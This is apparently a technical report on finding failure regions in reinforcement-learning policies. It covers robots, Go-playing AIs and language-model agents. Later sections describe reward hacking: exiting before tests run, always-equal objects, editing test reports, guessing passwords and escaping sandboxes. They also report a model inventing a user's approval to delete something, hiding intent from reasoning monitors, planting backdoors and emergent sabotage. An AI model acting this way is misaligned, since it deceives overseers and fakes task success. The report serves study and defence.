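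A region can be too wide or too narrow. If only small gaps cause crashes, "all left turns at junctions" is too wide because it also covers many safe turns, which could bring the average failure rate below the threshold and hide the problem. "Left turns at junction 7 with a 62 cm gap" may fit every logged crash but be too narrow to include the same failure at other junctions. The tester therefore needs new cases on both sides of the boundary. Passes just inside it suggest that the region is too wide, and failures just outside it show that it is too narrow.

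Even an accurate region may be useless to a monitor that cannot observe its features. Suppose 5% of starts are on slippery floors, where the robot fails 60% of the time, and it fails 1% of the time elsewhere. The simulator records friction, but the real robot has only a camera, which detects a shiny floor in 90% of slippery cases and 20% of the others. Shiny floors account for 23.5% of starts, and the robot fails on only 12% of those, so they do not count as a risk region at a threshold of 20%. The robot could measure wheel slip instead, or staff could keep it off wet floors.

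The feature also has to be available early enough to prevent the failure. In the shelf crash, a monitor could use the width of the gap at step 41, but the distance to the shelf at step 48 would come too late for the robot to avoid hitting it.

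## What weights and samples cannot establish

Suppose the team retrains the warehouse robot on corners and ramps, then runs 3,000 new tests from starts in their usual proportions, and every test passes. These results put an upper limit on the average failure rate over all starts, but they can't rule out a region where the robot nearly always fails.

### How much a run of passes proves

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

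p ≈ 3/n.

If a policy passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of 3,000 trials would be free of failures. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n.

Ramps make up 0.1% of starts, so the robot could fail on every ramp and still meet the bound. If retraining had not helped on ramps and the robot still failed on half of them, 3,000 tests would include no ramp failures about 22% of the time. To bound the failure rate on ramps at 5%, the tester needs about 60 passes from ramp starts, which would take about 60,000 tests drawn from normal use.

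The bound assumes that the tests are independent, that their starts come from the same mix as in normal use, and that the failure check catches every failure. Running 100 starts 30 times each gives 3,000 tests but only 100 independent starts. If the start alone decides the outcome, the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. If the failure check misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. If the robot moves to a building where ramps are 5% of starts, the old bound no longer applies. Tests picked with a failure predictor don't follow normal use either, so they need importance sampling.

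The 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, after n tests without a failure, is also invalid when a team chooses a policy by its test results. Suppose a team runs 300 tests on each of 50 checkpoints and ships one that never failed. Even if every checkpoint fails 1% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that at least one passes all 300 tests. Allowing for the choice among 50 checkpoints raises the bound to 6.9/n. The same problem arises when a team repairs the failures it found and reruns the same tests.

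### Two warehouses with the same log

Suppose two warehouses are identical except that the loading dock is level in warehouse A and ends in a drop in warehouse B. Suppose also that no logged episode reached the dock.

The probability of a log is the product, over all its steps, of the chance that the policy chose the logged action and the chance that the environment responded as it did. No logged step touches the dock, so these chances are the same in both buildings, and the log is equally probable in A and B. Any method that uses only the log therefore gives the same answer for both buildings. The dock is safe in A and dangerous in B, so that answer is wrong for one of them. A method that answers "safe" with probability q errs with probability 1 − q in A and q in B, so its error probability is at least one half in at least one building.

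More logging of the same kind doesn't help. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) includes a proof about learning from stored data in which the environments differ only in the final rewards of two actions missing from the dataset. The environments produce identically distributed data, so more data can't distinguish them. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves a related result for unlimited data on a good policy's long-run behaviour. A policy learned from those data may have a small chance of leaving the familiar states, and the data contain no information about how to get back. Its average reward can then be lower than the best possible by a half, however large the dataset.

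A tester can break the tie only by adding an assumption or new information.

One option is to assume that the failure rate changes smoothly as conditions change. If the policy fails on 1% of attempts at 4° ramps and the failure rate rises by at most 3 percentage points per degree, it fails on at most 19% of attempts at 10° ramps. But the log cannot establish the 3-point limit, and many physical failures, such as tipping over, are abrupt. To be useful, the assumption also needs a tested case near every untested one. With eight factors, as in Kim's study of a robot arm, a grid of ten values per factor has 100 million points.

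A known simulator supplies the missing transitions, so the tester can drive the simulated robot onto the dock and see what happens. But the simulator may be wrong. If its designers never measured the dock, the tester can't tell from the log whether they modelled it correctly.

The third assumption is coverage, meaning that the log contains, often enough, every state and action the final policy will meet. With a limited number of states, estimates from such a log approach the truth as the log grows, though it may have to grow a great deal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when there are very many states, good coverage is not enough to learn a good policy from a reasonable number of samples, even if the learner has a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one. Part of the difficulty is that the data can include states no policy would ever reach, which create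 misleading correlations.

### Weights without an environment

The final weights can show that the robot would drive forward at the dock, but not whether there is a drop.

The weights contain only the policy, but the failure rate also depends on the environment, the starting conditions and the definition of failure. In the original column of squares from the start of this report, a policy that tosses a coin in s2 and moves down everywhere else always reaches the bottom eventually, so it never fails. With ice on s1, the same policy with the same weights fails from s2 half the time.

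### What a verifier can prove

Weights do allow proofs about the policy's actions. A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time. For the warehouse robot, the condition might be that the policy brakes whenever the front sensor reads less than 20 cm, whatever the other sensors read. A proof would cover all such readings, including those missing from the log.

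The leading verifiers work out a range for each unit of the network from the ranges of its inputs, but these ranges can be too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two units both compute max(0, x), and the network outputs their difference. The output is always 0, but a verifier that bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1 gets an output range of −1 to 1. It then splits the problem into x < 0 and x ≥ 0. Both units are linear in each half, so the verifier gets the exact answer. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases.

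No known method avoids this kind of growth on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes test problems that turn logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause, where each clause lists three conditions and at least one must hold. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so a single unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) can detect the failure. For inputs from 0 to 1, two more units per variable can rule out values in between by computing max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − ½), which is zero only at 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes all these terms zero can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for all such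 puzzles would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), usually with a few minutes or less for each. The table gives the sizes of these problems.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to settle |
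|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Whether the certificate holds in every state of a bounded space with two to six dimensions |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Whether the advice meets set conditions over ranges of five inputs |
| Camera-based controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | Whether the output stays close to a simpler model, over ranges of four inputs |
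| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change its label |

The largest network is in the last row, where each proof covers only the surroundings of a single image. A proof of that kind for a policy would show that it acts consistently near one logged observation, but would not cover a ramp that is missing from the log. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the competition grew to 30 a year later. But it has added no network larger than VGG16, which has been included since 2022.

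Even for small changes to an image, it can take too long to settle whether a classifier is robust. Ladner and colleagues report a trial on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Of 60,000 problems, 2,994 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the problems for one network.

The safety certificates in the first row come closest to proving that a policy has no failure region. Each certificate defines a set of states, and the verifier proves that no state in the set violates the safety rule and that one step of the policy from any state in the set stays in the set. An episode that starts in the set therefore cannot fail. The second proof depends on how the environment behaves as well as on the policy, so the researchers build the equations of motion into the network before they verify it.

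The result is only as accurate as those equations. In another problem, about the stability of a small drone, the equations of motion are a network trained to approximate the drone, so a proof applies to the approximation rather than to the drone itself. The taxiing controller has a similar limit. The set of all possible camera images includes random noise, so the controller's designers put an image generator in front of it, and the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

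Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-place tool 94 times. A tester can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so using a second verifier is a sensible precaution.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

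A verifier may run out of time because a problem happens to be hard, but someone who trains a model can also deliberately make it hard to inspect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval program. The company plants a backdoor that lets it reverse the decision on any application by using a secret key to make a tiny change to the application.

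A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Undetectable backdoors provably exist under standard cryptographic assumptions.

| What the observer has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any queries | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
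| Weights and training data | Random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | It is hard to find a fully connected group planted in a random network of links |

In the first construction, the model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it does. A tester without the key can't produce a valid signature, so they can't find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Someone who read the model's code might notice the check, however. In the other two constructions, the company runs the normal training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Even an efficient observer who sees the weights, the data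 and those random numbers can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

These theorems are about classifiers. A policy that chooses between braking and driving on also classifies observations, so the signature construction seems to apply to it too. The other two cover simple training methods and don't automatically extend to the deep networks that reinforcement learning usually trains.

The theorems rule out a universal detector, a fast program that could read any network's weights and correctly report whether it contained a backdoor. Such a program would distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones, which the theorems show no efficient program can do. A training log from the same company wouldn't help, since the observer in the theorems already has the genuine training data.

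The warehouse robot's trouble on ramps differs from a backdoor because nobody chose the network's random numbers to hide it, and triggering it takes no secret key. Before retraining, even random testing would have found it, though slowly. Backdoored inputs, by contrast, must be extremely rare in normal data, or an ordinary accuracy test would expose them. The theorem is therefore no reason to stop looking for ordinary weaknesses, though they may still be hard to find.

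A team that has to use an outside trainer can reduce the risk of a backdoor without detecting one. It can supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer ran the agreed method. Adding random noise to the inputs can also disable a backdoor, but only if the team knows roughly how large the input changes that trigger it are. Further training is less dependable, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive it.

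### The gap that self-play left in KataGo

In the board game Go, the environment is fully known, and a program can simulate any position perfectly. Even so, KataGo, the strongest open Go program, had a large failure region that nobody planted. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the region by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

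1. They froze KataGo and let the adversary play against it. The adversary learned from its own moves alone, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it.
2. When it planned ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the network's outputs but not its weights.
3. They began with an early checkpoint of KataGo, because an untrained adversary loses every game to the final one and learns little. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved to a later checkpoint, and then let KataGo search further ahead.

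The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

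The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. In the games KataGo lost to it, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. A tester who searched for failures by ranking positions by low estimated value would have passed over nearly all the positions in these games.

One of the researchers learned the trick from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. In normal play, humans need the advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage but wasn't confident he could do so consistently.

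The checkpoints shared part of this weakness. An adversary that beat the final KataGo also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier checkpoint. Adversaries that beat the much earlier checkpoint did badly against both later versions. A team that had attacked only an early checkpoint would have found a real weakness, but not the one that persisted to the final version.

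### Attempts to close the gap

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

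| Defence | Positions KataGo examines per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure for May 2023 comes from Wang and colleagues. The attack on the December 2023 version led KataGo to give away two stones. All the other attacks in the table use rings. Human players find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next.

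The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one known attack also took little compute. A repaired policy will probably pass if the team tests it only on the failures that prompted the repair. A fresh search against the repaired policy is a much harder test, and in these experiments it used 5% to 26% as much compute as had gone into the defended program.

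Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter a large ring under attack, so it gets little training in evaluating one. More games of the same kind would then do little to fix the weakness.

Newer network designs may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer designs resisted the original ring adversary better than a purely convolutional one, though resisting a known attack is easier than resisting a new one. KataGo has since released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular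 groups among the weaknesses of Go programs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately silly moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap.

### What differences between checkpoints' weights can add

A team with two checkpoints can subtract one set of weights from the other, but the size of the difference is only loosely related to how much the policy changed. A unit that computes 3 × max(0, 2x) gives the same output as one that computes 1.5 × max(0, 4x), although both weights differ. Swapping two units along with their connections also changes many weights without changing behaviour. Conversely, if two actions have estimated values of 1.000 and 0.999, a tiny change in one weight can reverse the choice between them. Schaul and colleagues'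 measurements of churn showed that single updates often reverse the policy's choice of action.

The difference in weights between two saves also does not show where behaviour changed, because the policy uses the same weights in aisles and on ramps. A tester has to compare the two policies' actions to find out, and the weight difference adds nothing to that comparison. At most, an unusually large change in weights between two saves is a reason to test both.

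Differences inside the network are more useful once the tester has a failing case. Wang and colleagues removed a ring from a Go position by changing a single stone. KataGo's internal signals for the two positions were similar up to layer 25, then diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26. They also compared the original KataGo with a checkpoint trained on ring positions and found a similar pattern of differences. This suggests where in the network the weakness lies and what the extra training changed. But their analysis relied on the ring position, which an adversary had already found.

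For small policies, a verifier can use the old and new weights to prove that behaviour has not changed. The 2026 competition introduced a problem format that can describe several networks at once. A team that has retrained the robot on ramps could therefore check whether the old and new policies choose the same action for every observation in a given range of aisle conditions. If they do, and an episode stays within that range, the robot will behave exactly as it did before, and the old test results for aisles still apply.

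## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model that writes code or operates a computer is also a policy, but its failures can be harder to recognise than a robot's. Its state is the transcript so far and everything its actions have changed, such as files and databases. It acts by writing text, some of which calls tools. A configuration is a task, consisting of an instruction, the starting files, the available tools and a grader. The grader is a program or another model that scores the result. Developers often run several attempts at each task, so the training log can contain a success rate for each task, whereas a robot's log would have one outcome.

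Low rewards can reveal failures such as a robot falling over, but a coding agent may get a high reward for disabling a failing test. Earning reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. A tester who looks only at low rewards will miss failure regions where this occurs.

### When reward rises and success falls

Suppose an agent must repair a program, and the grader runs tests on the result. A tester reads a sample of the passing attempts from two checkpoints and counts how many involved cheating.

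| Checkpoint | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass by cheating | Attempts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 60% | 3% | 57% |
| Final | 90% | 54% | 36% |

The agent's reward on this task has increased greatly, but its true failure rate, f(x), has also risen, from 43% to 64%. Comparison with the halfway checkpoint shows that the final policy's suboptimality gap is at least 21 percentage points.

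Some experiments record both kinds of score throughout training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge model a deliberate bias and used a clean judge to score the same answers. When the biased judge favoured certain words or self-praise, its scores kept climbing after a certain training step while the clean judge's scores levelled off or fell. The models did not exploit every bias. The scores did not diverge in this way when the biased judge favoured a certain tone on one dataset or a certain format on the other. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward stopped rising for two models at about the time they began to cheat, and fell for two others.

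A tester can look for the same divergence by scoring a sample of attempts from each checkpoint with a second, more careful grader. The sample should come from the training tasks or very similar ones. The models that had learned to exploit the biased judge got worse on benchmarks close to their training data, but some lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat models.

### Success rates task by task

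An agent's average success rate can stay level while it gets better at some tasks and worse at others, so the tester needs a success rate for each task at each checkpoint. As with robots, the tester should confirm any apparent change with new attempts. Even if an agent's true success rate on a task stays at 50%, two batches of eight attempts will differ by four or more successes about 8% of the time.

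Sudden gains deserve as much attention as losses. A task that goes from zero to eight successes in eight attempts between two checkpoints may reflect a new skill or a newly discovered exploit, and a few transcripts will usually show which. Successes on a task that ought to be impossible are even more suspicious. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team) describes a task that required a broken tool, which the agent sometimes passed by reading the database behind the tool. Teams often filter training tasks by pass rate, keeping those the agent solves sometimes but not always. That filter would have kept this task, and training on it would have reinforced the exploit.

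Reward can also stay flat while behaviour changes. In one of the Accio Team's training runs, the reward barely moved for a long time, but the agent's use of simultaneous tool calls varied widely from step to step. The reward began to rise only after this pattern had settled. The team now tracks the number of turns, the length of each attempt and the pattern of tool calls alongside reward. A shift in any of them is a reason to read transcripts from that period, though it isn't evidence of a failure by itself.

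### Reading the transcripts

Nobody can read every transcript from a large training run, so developers use other models to review them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that rewarded it for passing tests. During training, it discovered two cheats that worked on many tasks. It could end the program with a success code before the tests had run, or raise an error that made the test software skip them. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, reviewed the attempts. It caught 95% of these cheats when given the agent's written reasoning and actions, but only 60% when given the actions alone.

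The reasoning helped because the agent often wrote down what it was about to do. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints training transcripts in which OpenAI models openly plan to cheat. In one, the model decides to make its program report success immediately whenever a particular input is empty. But training a model against a reviewer that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the reviewer's verdict out of the reward, which allows some cheating that training could have suppressed but keeps it visible.

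The Accio Team audits its transcripts in three stages.

1. Fixed rules flag suspicious actions, such as tampering with the grader, and unusual patterns, such as a high reward for very little work.
2. A reviewer reads every transcript in the context of its task. If it suspects anything, a second, independent review follows.
3. The team compares the most serious cases with the raw record of tool calls. It confirms a case only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the grading, and adds confirmed cases to the rules for the first stage.

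In its latest audit, the team confirmed four cases of reward hacking in 4,352 transcripts. The later stages matter because cheating was so rare. A single reviewer that caught 95% of cheats and wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts would flag about 47 of these transcripts, and only about four would contain real cheating.

Grouping cases by task and by method of cheating shows what needs repair. All four confirmed cases came from repeated attempts at the same task, so the task or its grader is probably at fault. If the same cheat appeared in hundreds of unrelated tasks, the weakness would more likely be in the test software they share, and the agent would have a general habit that could appear elsewhere.

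The reviewer also needs to be tested. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published MALT, a set of agent transcripts that includes examples of reward hacking. Some of the behaviour in MALT was prompted and some was natural, and the prompted cases may be easier to spot. The tester should add transcripts from the agent's own training, including some that the reviewer passed as honest. Without those passed transcripts, the tester can't estimate how many cheats the reviewer misses.

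### Telling grader errors from agent errors

The grader's score can disagree with the facts in either direction, and the remedy depends on which party made the mistake.

| | The agent did the task | The agent did not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | Real success | Exploit, or a grader that is too lenient |
| Grader fails it | Grader error | Agent failure, or an impossible task |

An agent can earn reward from a flawed grader without trying to exploit it. Some of the Accio Team's tasks required the agent to interpret images but gave it no working tool to do so. The agent made up plausible answers and sometimes earned reward for them. The task was also at fault, because no honest attempt could have succeeded.

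The team tests each task before training on it. A reference solution that uses only the agent's tools must pass, which shows that the task is possible. Deliberately bad attempts, including one that does nothing, must score lower. The team adds the grading files only after the agent has finished, because earlier agents had found the answers in them. Agents had also found answers on public websites, so the team checks what agents retrieve from the internet.

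Faults in the surrounding software can distort a comparison between checkpoints. The team ran its starting model and its finished one 597 times each on a benchmark. The success rate rose from 62.8% to 77.6%, a gain of 14.7 percentage points. But infrastructure faults caused 1.7% of the starting model's attempts to fail and 0.5% of the finished model's. If none of those attempts counted as a success, leaving them out reduces the gain to about 14.1 points. That reduction is small here, but one of the same size could account for most of an apparent change of one or two points.

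When several models contribute to one result, the tester can hold all but one of them fixed. Fei and colleagues trained a memory model to write notes. A second model answered questions from the notes, and a third judged the answers. The researchers froze the second and third models, so a better answer had to come from better notes. They also wrote questions to test for particular kinds of failure, such as leaving a fact out, recording it too vaguely or confusing an old fact with its replacement. Unlike a single overall score, a wrong answer to one of these questions points to a type of mistake.

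### Comparing checkpoints from the same point

A long task can go wrong hundreds of steps before it ends. To find out whether an earlier checkpoint would have avoided the mistake, the tester has to restore both the agent's working environment and the text it had seen.

Snapshots can restore the environment, but a saved chat is not enough to restore what the model saw. Converting the model's tokens to text and back can change them. The software around the agent may also have shortened or summarised the history during the task, so the agent may not have seen the full chat at that point. The Accio Team records the exact input and output tokens of every model call and marks each place where the history was rewritten. It keeps the grader's hidden data and any later information out of the restored transcript.

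Fei and colleagues do something similar during training. They start eight attempts from separate copies of the same memory and assign the score for each part of the conversation to the notes written in that part. An attempt can therefore get credit for its early notes and a penalty for later ones.

The restart point affects what the comparison means. A checkpoint that continues another's transcript has to work with plans it might never have made, and it may continue a cheat it would not have started. A tester who wants to know whether the older checkpoint would have cheated should restart before the first mention of cheating in the transcript.

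### What Anthropic found in its training data

Developers now publish some of what they find in their training transcripts. The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

Part of the model's training took place on simulated computers, which it operated through the screen. In a small share of these tasks, it reached a login page but had no password. Guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or taking more drastic steps, such as creating new access keys, sometimes worked and earned reward. People reading transcripts noticed this fairly early in the run. Anthropic then audited every environment of this kind and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It has removed those environments from future runs until it can fix them.

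Anthropic had tested the environments for such openings before training, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find them. It had not retested the older environments after improving its methods. It has since found that weaker models discover more of these openings when given much more computing time and better instructions. A team can therefore search for exploits before training, but it has to repeat the search as its models improve.

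Anthropic also had automated classifiers screen training episodes for three kinds of misconduct. The first was trying to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large group of coding environments, this cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models.

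Both figures help find failure regions. Rewarded cheating shows where a grader is broken now, while unrewarded attempts show where the agent would exploit a flaw if it found one. The environments with the most attempts are therefore good places to look for the next exploit. Anthropic cautions that attempt rates depend heavily on the environment and that some of the flagged behaviour may be harmless in context.

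The measured rate of password and key misuse depends heavily on which environments are included. On a fixed set of older environments, the classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes, and none of Mythos 5.1's. Across Mythos 5.1's whole training mix, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. A team that tracked only the older set to keep its comparisons fair would have concluded that the problem had gone.

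### Do cheats learned in training spread?

Reviewing training transcripts would be more valuable if cheating in training predicted what a model does elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about three ways to cheat on coding tests, through either additional training documents or instructions. The cheats were exiting before the tests could fail, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and altering the test report. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments where these cheats worked.

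The model's scores on tests of broader misconduct worsened at the point in training when it learned to cheat. When it worked on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage it in 12% of attempts. About half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats but left much of the misconduct in agent tasks, so a tester who looked only at chats would have concluded that the failure was gone.

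*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated in more than 99% of episodes. The amount of cheating in a training log therefore does not determine how far the misconduct spreads, and how the model interpreted the cheating seems to matter as well.

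Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from the UK AI Security Institute, used the same three cheats with openly available models, which learned to cheat reliably but showed only some of the broader misconduct. As its title indicates, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that cheated without becoming severely misaligned.

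There is better support for the narrower claim that a model which cheats on some tasks will cheat on similar ones. The models that learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* also cheated on two standard sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set, perhaps because cheating was harder there too. How far cheating spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After training on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models also used the others more often, but Qwen models did so only when instructed to cheat.

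Checkpoints can show whether a more general disposition is growing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far a model follows what it believes its grader wants. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the developer preferred its opposite. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The "grader gap" is

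(how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of about zero.

They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while comparisons between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. Whether the model was honest about breaking a promise also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, slightly at the early checkpoint and strongly at the late one.

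As a check, they measured a GPT-OSS model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap for one coding style was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model. Since even an unmodified model can have a sizeable gap, the measure works better for comparing checkpoints than for judging a single one.

### From training to released models

Password guessing is the clearest published case of a training failure that recurred in new settings. After finding the flawed environments, Anthropic built new tests with login pages in environments that had not shown the problem in training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess passwords in every attempt, and in about 20% of attempts it went further. But all of Anthropic's released models guessed passwords in every attempt, and without a comparison model that had never trained in the flawed environments, the test can't show how much of the guessing came from them.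 On a separate set of unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 showed some form of reward hacking about 15% of the time.

Some failures have become much rarer with each release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Removing flawed environments may have contributed, but so may other changes in training. The 5.2 models also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, so the rate in real use could be higher.

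Further training does not always help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to correct reward hacking in small grid-based games. Closing one loophole may not be enough either, as KataGo's repairs showed. According to MIRI, when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

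In real use inside Anthropic, automated checks found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, it needed a user's approval to delete something and invented a quotation from the user to serve as that approval. None of the three classifiers described in Anthropic's training review was designed to detect invented approvals. The closest one was designed to detect false statements in the model's final report on its own work, so a similar act in training could have gone unnoticed.

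Testing can also reveal exploits that no earlier model had shown. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two. In one, the model had to speed up a training program, and it moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed part. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. A reviewer looking for known cheats, such as skipped tests, could easily have missed both.

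An outside partner found another failure that Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. The partner had put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model sent code that retrieved files it was not supposed to see. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and described the behaviour as closely related to reward hacking.

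The training review gave some warning of this failure, since attempts to get information from outside a task's own materials were common. But it did not identify the compiler as a way to get that information. If the model used the compiler this way once in 3,000 trials, even a test of 1,000 trials in that exact environment would have had about a 72% chance of missing the behavior.

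## Monitoring a deployed agent with what was found

A team that deploys an agent usually knows of failures it hasn't repaired and has probably missed others. A monitor is a program that watches the running agent and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that a person or another program can step in. The failure regions found in earlier testing help the team choose what to measure, and a tester can use them to produce failing episodes on demand.

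### From a region to an alarm

To turn a region into a monitor, the team chooses features that the agent can observe in time, combines them into a score at each step, sets a threshold and decides what happens when the score crosses it.

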